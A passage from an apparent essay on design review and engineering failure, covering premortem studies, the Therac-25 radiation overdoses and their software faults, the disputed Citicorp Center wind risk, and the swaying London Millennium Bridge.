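$$(\text{forecast probability}-\text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The premortem prompt lowered the score by an average of 0.013. Taken alone, this result was significant ($p = 0.019$), but after a correction for the number of prompts it was not ($p = 0.089$). A prompt to start from the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in a reference class of similar cases, lowered the score by 0.016 and remained significant. The models were predicting events rather than criticising plans. A model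 also has no colleagues to offend, so the experiment leaves out the social benefit that Klein considers most important.

The most detailed record of premortems on real projects comes from Savannah River, where teams held 39 premortems of about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. EFCOG then examined the risk registers (the lists project managers use to track risks) of projects that later had a more systematic review. Of the 425 risks in those registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and 112 (26%) from the later reviews.

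EFCOG concluded that premortems identify "the vast majority of risks", but the premortem always came first, when nobody had yet listed the obvious ones. If the systematic reviews had come first, they might have had the higher share. The percentage has the same flaw as Fagan's figure for software inspections, because the total includes only what somebody found. EFCOG also did not report how many of the listed risks occurred, or whether projects with premortems failed less often than those without.

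About 19% of the risks from premortems were major, meaning they were either rated high or classed as *force majeure* (major events beyond the project's control). EFCOG found roughly the same proportion among the 112 additional risks from the later reviews, which would mean the premortems had missed about 21 major risks. EFCOG suggests that the later reviewers found more because they knew more about the project by then, or because their lists of standard risk topics helped.

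### Knowledge that nobody mentions

A premortem gives a team no new information about the world, although members can combine what they know in new ways, and one person's reason for the failure may remind another of something. If no one at the tank factory knows that the cleaning fluid leaves a sticky deposit, imagining an overflow is unlikely to reveal that both floats can jam together. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* attributes the possible benefit of a premortem to the imagination of "knowledgeable individuals" and to making doubts legitimate.

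Defenders of the method reply that teams often have the missing knowledge but do not use it. Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field and would take hours to run on them. The developers then revealed that they had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive realised that the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, although nobody had mentioned any time constraint in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

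Klein demonstrated the same reluctance in a class he taught in 2022. He gave the audience time to study the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed something odd about the order of events but had explained it away.

A simple formula shows how far this reply goes. Let $k$ be the chance that somebody in the room knows about a flaw or could work it out, and $s$ the chance that this person speaks up. The chance that the team catches the flaw is then

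$$d = k \times s.$$

Suppose a premortem raises $s$ from 50% to 90%. If $k$ is 60%, the team's chance of catching the flaw rises from 30% to 54%, a large gain for an afternoon's work. If $k$ is only 5%, the chance rises from 2.5% to 4.5%, and the team will almost certainly miss the flaw either way. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $k$ for the kinds of failure that escape design reviews. Klein's cases show that $k$ is sometimes high, but he chose them to promote the method, and the teams might have found the same problems later without it.

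Inviting people with different experience should raise $k$, which is a good reason for the "wild card" at Savannah River. A former leader of an external review team for the US military writes in an Atlantic Council article that his team used premortems on a couple of dozen military concepts, and that the team and the sponsors learned something new every time. He is an advocate of the method, and learning something new is an easy standard to meet, but his account fits the idea that a fresh group can get more out of a plan than the people who wrote it did.

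Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn, however, that a premortem in government may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They also warn that participants may use it to water down a plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They have therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This may help people speak freely, but a smaller group is likely to know less, and without a record nobody can check later whether anyone predicted the failure that occurred.

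## Failures from interactions between parts that work

The slow sensor in the tank example could cause an overflow even though no part had failed. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes a real accident of this kind, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its unfolding landing legs produced brief false signals, which was normal. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so their software shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

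The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is a more serious example, though a less clear one, because its software contained programming errors. But those errors were dangerous only in combination with other routines, the timing of an operator's keystrokes, and the lack of a mechanical safeguard.

### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 treated tumours near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, then evened out the beam with a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. For X-rays, a turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path, and for electron treatment it moved in magnets that spread the beam. In a third position, meant to be used with the beam off, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would strike. The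 main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits to prevent this. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, partly by adapting routines from older machines, and apparently left very little documentation.

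*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. AECL installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses of radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
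| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer, which surgeons repaired |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
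| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The doses are rough estimates, because clinics that simulated the faults obtained very different values. Investigators traced the two Tyler accidents to one software fault and the second Yakima accident to another. Nobody can establish which errors caused the other three accidents.

### Tyler: eight seconds of editing

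In March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to reach the bottom of the screen, and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instrument that measured it. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators routinely did after a pause, and the patient received a second burst.

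AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked out how to produce it at will. They had to edit the prescription very quickly, which took Hager some practice.

The software ran several tasks at once, and these communicated by reading and changing shared variables. A program like this can have a *race condition*, meaning that the result depends on which task gets to a variable first. Leveson and Turner clarified the explanation that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though they say it leaves some questions unanswered. The sequence was roughly this:

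1. The operator enters X-ray mode and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes, and sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
2. A routine called Datent uses one of the two bytes to choose the machine's settings for X-rays. It then calls a routine called Magnet, which takes about eight seconds to set several magnets.
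3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moves the cursor up, changes X-rays to electrons and returns to the command line. The keyboard task updates the shared variable.
4. A separate task, called Hand, uses the other byte to turn the turntable to the electron position.
5. Magnet finishes without detecting the change. Datent finds the flag set, so the program goes on to the next phase with the X-ray settings still in place.

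The machine was now ready to fire an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable set for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that the beam and turntable settings matched.

Magnet was supposed to catch the operator's change with the help of a short waiting routine, Ptime. Simplified, the two routines look like this:

```
Magnet:
    set the magnet flag
    repeat until all magnets are set:
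        set the next magnet
        call Ptime
        if Ptime found a change, go back to Datent

Ptime:
    repeat until the waiting time is over:
        if the magnet flag is set, look for a change
        if there is one, go back to Magnet
    clear the magnet flag
```

Ptime checks for changes only while the magnet flag is set, but it clears the flag at the end of its first run. When Magnet calls Ptime again for each later magnet, Ptime no longer checks, so the program ignores any change made after the first magnet.

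Read separately, Ptime appears to wait, look for changes and clear the flag when it finishes, and Magnet appears to call Ptime for every magnet and respond to changes. A reader has to follow the flag between the two routines to find the mistake. Even then, the reader might think that ignoring a change would result in an ordinary dose of the wrong kind of radiation. To recognise the danger, the reader must also know that Hand acts on the new value while Datent keeps the old one.

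The same code had a second race. The flag for completed data entry recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line, but the operator might since have moved it away to edit something. AECL fixed the first race by clearing the magnet flag at the end of the Magnet subroutine, and the second by adding a variable that shows when the cursor is off the command line.

A good reviewer could still have objected to this software without finding either race. Leveson and Turner point out that the tasks shared memory with no real synchronisation, so one task could change a variable after another task had checked it but before that task acted on it. A specialist in concurrent programs might have rejected the whole approach. But the FDA's reviewer complained in 1986 of an apparent lack of software specifications and of a test plan, so a specialist would have had little to read. The accidents are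 therefore evidence of poor engineering as well as of the limits of review.

Ordinary use did not expose the fault quickly either. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, and the operator had become faster with experience.

### Yakima: the 256th pass

In January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. Before the main treatment, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check where the beam would strike. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. When he started the beam, the mirror was still in its path.

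The software should have prevented this. While the machine was getting ready, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a shared variable called Class3. Another routine checked the position of the turntable unless Class3 was zero.

Leveson and Turner explain that Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 gave zero, so on every 256th pass the program skipped the check. The overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment. AECL's correction was simply to have Set-Up Test give Class3 a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

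Like the binary search bug, this error occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. A reviewer could have found it in Set-Up Test by asking what happens after 255. But the error matters because zero turns off a safety check, and the code that does this was in a different routine.

Testers would probably have missed it too. If each "set" command falls on a random pass, $n$ attempts all miss the dangerous one with probability $(255/256)^n$. That is 96% for ten attempts, and a tester would need about 177 for an even chance of seeing the fault.

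### What the 1983 fault tree left out

AECL had analysed the Therac-25 with a fault tree in March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose. The analysts excluded remaining software errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. They assumed that the computer would make mistakes only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Yet they included the events "Computer selects wrong energy" and "Computer selects wrong mode" in the tree, and assigned them probabilities of $10^{-11}$ and $4\times10^{-9}$ without justifying either number in the report.

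If the second number is a chance per treatment, and eleven machines each treated 50 patients a day for 300 days a year, the computer would select the wrong mode about once in 1,500 years. The machine at Tyler combined one mode's settings with the other mode's turntable position twice in three weeks.

The numbers may have been reasonable for random hardware faults, but a reader would naturally take "Computer selects wrong mode" to cover every cause, including software. Leaving out software amounts to setting its probability at zero. If the chance of a hardware cause is $4\times10^{-9}$ and the chance of a software cause is one in a million, the total is about 250 times the published figure.

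A later safety estimate did more direct harm. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected that a switch reporting the turntable's position was faulty. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switches and told hospitals that, by its analysis, safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could malfunction after such an improvement. An FDA official came to think that the software fault behind the second Yakima accident had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. If so, the new switches had not solved the problem.

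Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in 30 years of investigating software-related accidents or reading reports of them, she had always found a probabilistic assessment that somebody had used to argue that the accident could not happen. But we can't tell from accidents alone how often such assessments were right.

### What AECL did after the accidents

AECL produced a very different safety analysis once it knew about the accidents. It sent the FDA a draft in June 1987 and issued the final report in November 1988. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes the three parts of this analysis: a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), new fault trees and an inspection of the code by an outside consultant.

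The new trees included software. AECL gave every software event the same failure rate, $10^{-4}$ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL's analysts acknowledged that the results depended on the rate they chose, but the trees still showed which failures could combine to cause harm.

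The consultant examined the software for the most dangerous functions and found no path through the code that would make it work incorrectly. AECL accepted this result for shutting off the beam, controlling its symmetry and calibrating the dose, and added no further hardware interlocks for those functions. The inspection could not give much confidence in the software for spreading the electron beam and selecting its energy, because the code was complex and used many variables, and the consultant had limited time. AECL therefore added interlocks for these two functions that worked independently of the computer.

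This was a sensible way to use a review that had found no flaws, since flaws in this code were so hard to find. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could have had much confidence in the other functions either, given how the tasks interacted, but they consider AECL's overall approach conservative.

### Protection against an unknown fault

The Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25, but its protective interlock circuits kept the beam from turning on. Students at the University of Chicago learned radiotherapy on a Therac-20, and its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class began. After the Chicago centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas, he found that certain ways of editing the prescription made the fuses blow.

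Whoever designed those circuits did not need to know about the bug, because an interlock that detects a dangerous beam can stop it whether the cause is a race condition, a counter that has returned to zero or a broken wire. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, although nobody had yet found either software fault. Canadian regulators asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it before the later accidents. The device would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose. At Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator wanted, a device that measured the radiation itself might have been necessary.

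The FDA eventually adopted this reasoning. In February 1987, one of its directors wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way in which the software might fail. AECL's final changes included the turntable sensor and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner report that Ed Miller of the FDA would not say that investigators had found every software problem, but he was confident that the added safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

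An interlock protects only against dangers that somebody has defined. Some users complained that the Therac-25 gave 10 to 30% too little radiation, which a device that detects overdoses would miss. An interlock can also hide a fault. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing ever since the centre acquired its Therac-20, but nobody had traced the cause. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25. The older machine's record was poor evidence that those routines were safe, because its hardware had been preventing the injuries they could cause.

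### Are such accidents inevitable?

Adding a safety device adds a part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and stopped coolant from reaching the core, which partly melted.

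The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anybody can intervene. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities as complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

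Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He thought adding backups made matters worse, because it increased complexity and encouraged people to take risks. If he is right, reviewers cannot make such a system safe by listing its failures more carefully. He concluded that people should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

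Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They credited their safety to habits such as constant attention to possible failure, duplicated checks, and letting front-line staff make decisions in a crisis; on a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

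Leveson and colleagues think both sides are mistaken. Perrow classified whole industries, although engineers can build loosely or tightly coupled systems in the same industry. His classification also predicts accident rates badly. He rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. Mining is more dangerous than its position on his chart suggests. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He also treated redundancy as the main way to improve safety. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts, which often makes the system less complex.

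They object that the organisations the high-reliability researchers studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when they could delay or divert flights. A sailor who aborts a carrier landing almost always makes the safer choice, but a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway. The researchers also chose organisations for their good safety records, which is as misleading as studying only disasters, because less safe organisations may have had the same habits.

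Leveson promotes a rival approach, so she is not a neutral judge, and some of her evidence supports Perrow. If air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, then coupling matters much as he said, as Dulac and colleagues acknowledge. Low accident rates do not refute Perrow, since he made no claim about frequency, but a theory that predicts an accident at some unspecified time is very hard to test.

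Perrow's claim that such accidents are "inevitable" is therefore difficult to defend, but reviewers can still use his two properties. They can look for places where one unforeseen interaction could cause serious harm on its own, and ask for an independent safeguard there. In 1983, a reviewer of the Therac-25 could have seen that its software had replaced the old interlocks, and objected without reading any code.

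## Loads and conditions that the reviewers did not assume

The Therac-25 was dangerous because of how its own parts combined, but other designs fail because of something outside them that the engineers left out of their calculations. Engineers check a design only for certain *operating conditions*, meaning the loads, environment, inputs and users they intend it for.

The best-known example is the Citicorp Center in New York, a 59-storey tower completed in 1977. A year later its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that wind striking its corners could bring it down, and welders strengthened it at night without the public knowing of the danger. But since 2019, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have argued that corner winds were less dangerous than the winds the engineers had allowed for. The London Millennium Bridge is a less disputable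 example, because thousands of people felt it move.

### A tower on four columns

A church owned one corner of the Citicorp site and agreed to sell if the bank built it a new church on the same corner, with none of the tower's columns passing through the building. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the *New Yorker* article that made the case public, describes how LeMessurier met this condition. He raised the tower on four nine-storey columns and put one in the middle of each side, so that the corners project 72 feet beyond them. Behind the façade, 48 diagonal braces, arranged as chevrons in six tiers, carry loads from the corners to the middle of each side.

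The steel frame weighed 25,000 tons, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building. Such a light tower would sway noticeably, so LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper, a 410-ton concrete block near the top that floats on oil and counteracts the sway by its inertia. He intended it for the tenants' comfort, not as a safety device.

In an ordinary tower with columns at the corners, the worst wind blows straight at a face. According to Morgenstern, New York's building code required engineers to calculate only for such winds. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, found that until late 1968 the code had required buildings to resist wind "from any direction". The engineer Matthys Levy told Kremer that this requirement remained implicit in the newer code.

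LeMessurier said that he did not examine corner winds, which engineers call quartering winds, until people were working in the tower. Two senior colleagues contradicted him. Robert McNamara, who managed the project in the Cambridge office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied corner winds early and concluded that face winds were worse. Stanley Goldstein, the partner in charge in New York, said the structure had made it "seem obvious" that a tower designed for face winds could withstand corner winds. If they are right, the engineers had thought of corner winds and dismissed them.

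### Bolts instead of welds

LeMessurier's drawings specified full welds where sections of the braces met. Bethlehem Steel, which was building the frame, offered Citicorp a credit of $250,000 if it could use bolts instead, and LeMessurier's New York office accepted on 1 August 1974. *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro, 2016) explains that the design team gave Bethlehem the forces at each joint, Bethlehem designed bolts to carry them, and reviewers approved the shop drawings (the detailed drawings a fabricator works from).

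The request was reasonable, and the bolts were strong enough for the forces the design team had supplied. But a fully welded joint is about as strong as the steel it connects, so it can hold even if the wind load was seriously underestimated. Bolts sized for a calculated force have much less spare strength.

Accounts differ about when LeMessurier learned of the change. LeMessurier said he heard of it only in May 1978, while discussing braces for two new towers in Pittsburgh. McNamara says he presented the proposal to LeMessurier, who discussed its technical implications with him. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* blames the fragmented way several firms shared the work, and compares it with the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City, where a changed drawing was also not thoroughly reviewed.

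### How 40% becomes 160%

In June 1978, LeMessurier calculated that a corner wind increased the force in half of the braces by 40%. Simple geometry gives a similar figure. A wind blowing directly at a corner is equivalent to two winds at right angles, each with about 71% of its force, so a brace that takes the full load from both carries 1.41 times what it would carry in a face wind of the same total force.

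The braces themselves were strong enough for this, but the joints had less margin. Wind pulls a joint apart, while the weight of the building presses it together, so the bolts need to carry only the difference. With illustrative figures, suppose that a face wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75. The bolts carry

$$100-75=25.$$

If a corner wind raises the pull by 40%, the building gets no heavier, and the bolts carry

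$$140-75=65.$$

That is 2.6 times as much, an increase of 160%. In general, if the wind's pull is $T$ and the weight's compression is $C$, a 40% rise in $T$ increases the force on the bolts by

$$40\%\times\frac{T}{T-C}.$$

When the weight cancels more of the wind's pull, the joint seems to need fewer bolts but is more sensitive to an error in the wind load.

Engineers knew about this sensitivity, and the steel industry's specification allowed for it by letting them subtract only three quarters of the weight's effect. In New York, LeMessurier found that his team had classified the braces as trusses, which were exempt from that rule, and had subtracted the full effect. Vardaro gives an example from Vanessa Rodriguez of Penn State in which each bolt can carry 100,000 pounds. The first two rows of this table show her figures, and the third adds the 40% rise.

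| Assumption | Wind's pull (thousand lb) | Weight subtracted | Force on bolts | Bolts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face wind, all of the weight | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 |
| Face wind, three quarters of the weight | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 8 |
| 40% more pull, three quarters of the weight | 2,800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 16 |

The joints had four bolts. In this example, the classification error alone halves the number of bolts, and the corner wind doubles the number needed again.

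### The students and the repairs of 1978

Morgenstern wrote that LeMessurier had examined corner winds after a call from an engineering student in New Jersey, whose name nobody remembered. Writers later identified the student as Diane Hartley, who was writing a Princeton thesis about the tower. But Lee DeCarolis, in *Citicorp Building*, says he was the caller. He was a first-year architecture student whose professor thought the columns were in the wrong place, and he knew nothing about corner winds or bolts. By Morgenstern's account, LeMessurier himself brought up corner winds, explaining that the columns were in the best position to resist them, and later did the calculation for a class he taught.

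Hartley did find the problem on paper. Whitbeck and Plosky (2006), in *William LeMessurier*, report that a junior engineer in the New York office sent her the plans and calculations. She noticed that no second engineer had initialled the calculations, although checking and initialling was the usual practice. Her own figures showed much higher stresses in corner winds. When she asked about this, the engineer assured her that the building was safe, and she deferred to him, as an undergraduate might be expected to. She printed his assurance in her thesis alongside the figures that contradicted it, and her supervisor, David Billington, queried the inconsistency.

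On 26 July, LeMessurier went to Ontario to show his calculations to Alan Davenport, who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel during its design. According to Morgenstern, Davenport's team told him that the 40% figure was correct in theory but could be higher in a real storm, because the tower would vibrate. LeMessurier then calculated the forces on each joint. He concluded that the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, would fail in a storm likely to occur once in 16 years, and that the whole tower would then collapse.

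A yearly chance of 1 in 16 amounts to

$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{10}\approx 48\%$$

over ten years. With the damper working, he put the chance at 1 in 55 a year. But the damper needed electricity, and the storm that endangered the joints might also cut the power, much as one sticky deposit could jam both floats in the tank example. Leslie Robertson, an engineer whom the insurers' lawyers brought in, refused to count the damper as protection at all.

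LeMessurier told Citicorp about the problem on 2 August. Over the next two months, crews worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., welding two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints. The bank told the press that there was no danger, and a newspaper strike prevented further questions. City agencies and the Red Cross secretly planned an evacuation. The crews had already repaired the most critical joints when Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September, and the storm turned out to sea. LeMessurier estimated that by October the tower could survive a 700-year storm without the damper.

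### The calculations at NIST

In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) checked the central claim with methods unavailable in the 1970s. They used wind-tunnel measurements from Tokyo Polytechnic University, where sensors had recorded the pressure at hundreds of points on a model 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. From these they calculated the forces at every instant in a 238-metre building with a central core, mid-side columns and chevron braces like Citicorp's.

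The researchers found that face winds were worse than corner winds. The peak overturning moment, which measures the wind's tendency to topple the building, was 6.58 giganewton metres in a face wind and 4.35 in a corner wind, about a third less. Peak forces in the four legs were 20 to 30% lower in corner winds. The load in one of the lowest braces reached 72% of capacity in a face wind and 53% in a corner wind. They called for others to re-examine why LeMessurier had strengthened the tower.

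The researchers acknowledged several limits to this result. Their building was similar but not identical to Citicorp's, and they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves because they had no complete set of blueprints. They left out the wind on the sloping crown. The model in Tokyo stood in open terrain, whereas Citicorp has tall neighbours that disturb the wind. The researchers could not tell how much this mattered because the original test data had not been released.

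They checked columns, legs and braces, but not the bolted joints that LeMessurier feared would fail. Their load combination adds the building's weight to the wind's effect. That is right for finding the greatest compression in a brace, but the bolts were in danger when the wind pulled against the weight. If corner winds put less force into the braces, they should also pull less on the joints, so the result still counts against LeMessurier's fear, but it does not show how much margin the bolts had.

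Dat Duthinh, one of the NIST researchers, later obtained the 1975 wind-tunnel results. *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* (Duthinh, 2020) reports that the test model included the buildings within 2,000 feet, which removes much of the doubt about the neighbours. It also reports that LeMessurier said in a 1995 lecture that face winds produced higher overturning moments than corner winds. Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier thought the braces were in danger because he treated a corner wind as two full face winds acting at once, each at its peak, which would double the force in some braces and cancel it in others. The peaks in the two directions do not actually coincide. Computers at the time could not calculate the force in each brace from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine averages and measures of variation, and make some assumption about how the loads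 in the two directions coincided.

This reconstruction is plausible but has weaknesses. It matches a sketch from the 1995 lecture, in which the force doubles, better than it matches the 40% increase that Morgenstern reported. Duthinh also finds it surprising that LeMessurier made this mistake after consulting Davenport, who had developed methods for exactly this kind of randomness. Duthinh cites the current American standard in support, but under that standard engineers apply 75% of the face load in both directions at once. A brace whose force would double under two full winds would then carry 1.5 times its face-wind force, a slightly larger increase than LeMessurier's 40%. The rule is a simplification for designers who lack detailed measurements, so it does not refute the NIST analysis, but it does suggest that an engineer in 1978 could reasonably have been alarmed.

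The fullest recent history, Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025), does not settle whether the collapse risk was real. It draws on LeMessurier's private file, including his 30-page account of the errors, called Project SERENE. *'The Great Miscalculation' Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (Marani, 2025) reports that Greenburg found the account in an archive at Harvard. He also had Morgenstern's interview notes. The American Society of Civil Engineers' review, *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), describes the risk as real and does not mention the NIST work. LeMessurier's files are good evidence of what he believed and when, but whether he was right depends on the wind and the joints.

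### If the tower was safe in corner winds

If NIST is right, Citicorp is no longer a clear case of reviewers missing a fatal load. In that case, McNamara and Goldstein's account would mean that the original engineers considered corner winds and were right to dismiss them, and that LeMessurier raised a false alarm four years after his office approved the bolts. No joint failed, so there is no wreckage to examine that could settle the question.

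The error over trusses and columns would remain, because it did not depend on the wind's direction. Duthinh argues in NIST's *Blown Away* that a tower "safely designed for head-on winds" would have been safe in corner winds too, whether its joints were bolted or welded. But by LeMessurier's account, the joints were not safely designed for head-on winds. In Rodriguez's example, they needed eight bolts for a head-on wind and had four. Some strengthening may therefore have been justified even if the emergency was not, and Duthinh acknowledges that the corner wind was not the only reason for the repair.

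The formula for the bolts does not depend on the dispute either. Whatever the true wind load was, replacing welds with bolts made the tower more sensitive to any error in it. The reviewers of the shop drawings could have asked how wrong the wind load would have to be before a joint failed. With the illustrative wind pull of 100 and opposing force of 75, the bolts need to carry 25. Bolts twice that strong would carry 50, and a 25% increase in the wind's pull would load them to their limit.

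The decision to repair is also easier to defend than the calculation behind it. The repairs cost between $4 million and $8 million. Even if LeMessurier had given his analysis only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the yearly risk of collapse would have been about 1 in 160, in an occupied skyscraper in midtown Manhattan. Waiting for better methods would have taken decades.

### The Millennium Bridge

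On 10 June 2000, a slender footbridge opened across the Thames in London, and between 80,000 and 100,000 people crossed it on the first day. With up to 2,000 people on it at a time, the deck swayed sideways by as much as 7 centimetres, and some people stopped and held on to the railings. The operators closed the bridge two days later, and its engineers at Arup began investigating why it had moved.

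Arup had designed the bridge for the weight of a crowd and the vertical force of footsteps, as British standards required, but not for the much smaller sideways force. A person walking takes about two steps a second and pushes slightly left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. In a crowd on a steady surface, these pushes mostly cancel out.

People walking on a swaying bridge adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average they then push more in the direction the deck is already moving. This increases the sway, which makes them adjust more. The load therefore depends on how the bridge responds to it, so a reviewer could not have represented it properly as a fixed force in a table.

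Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, measured this effect by having groups of people walk on the closed bridge. Each person contributed an average force of about $kV$, where $V$ is the deck's sideways speed at that point and $k$ is about 300 newton-seconds per metre. The bridge's own damping, its capacity to absorb energy from the movement, resists with a force of $4\pi\zeta fMV$ at the middle of the span. Here $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, $f$ is the frequency of the sway in hertz and $M$ is the modal mass, the effective mass taking part in the movement. People spread evenly along the span have on average half the effect of people in the middle, so $N$ people contribute $NkV/2$. The two forces are equal when

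$$N=\frac{8\pi\zeta fM}{k}.$$

With fewer people than this, any sway dies away, and with more, it grows. Take a span with 1% damping, a frequency of 1 hertz and a modal mass of 150,000 kilograms (round figures, not the bridge's own). The critical number is

$$\frac{8\pi\times0.01\times1\times150{,}000}{300}\approx126.$$

150 people could set this span swaying, though a test with 100 would show nothing alarming. In Arup's tests on the northern span, the movement stayed small until about 160 people were walking, then increased quickly.

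In the formula, the critical number is proportional to the damping, so raising the damping from 1% to 20% would raise the critical number from 126 to about 2,500. To increase the damping, Arup installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned mass dampers. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

The problem could have been foreseen, because when Dallard and colleagues searched the literature afterwards, they found earlier cases of crowds making bridges sway sideways, including a footbridge in Japan that Fujino and colleagues had described in 1993. But the British standard did not cover this effect, and the engineers who relied on the standard did not know about it. Arup could study the missing load directly by putting people on the bridge, counting them and measuring what happened, whereas the corner wind at Citicorp had to be reconstructed.

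Researchers still disagree about what made the bridge sway. The usual explanation was that people fell into step with the bridge, and so with each other, until their pushes added up. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue that this confuses cause and effect. In their models, people walking at their own pace, out of step with each other, can on average add energy to the sway just by placing their feet to keep their balance. Once the deck is moving strongly, some of them may fall into step with it, which can increase the movement.

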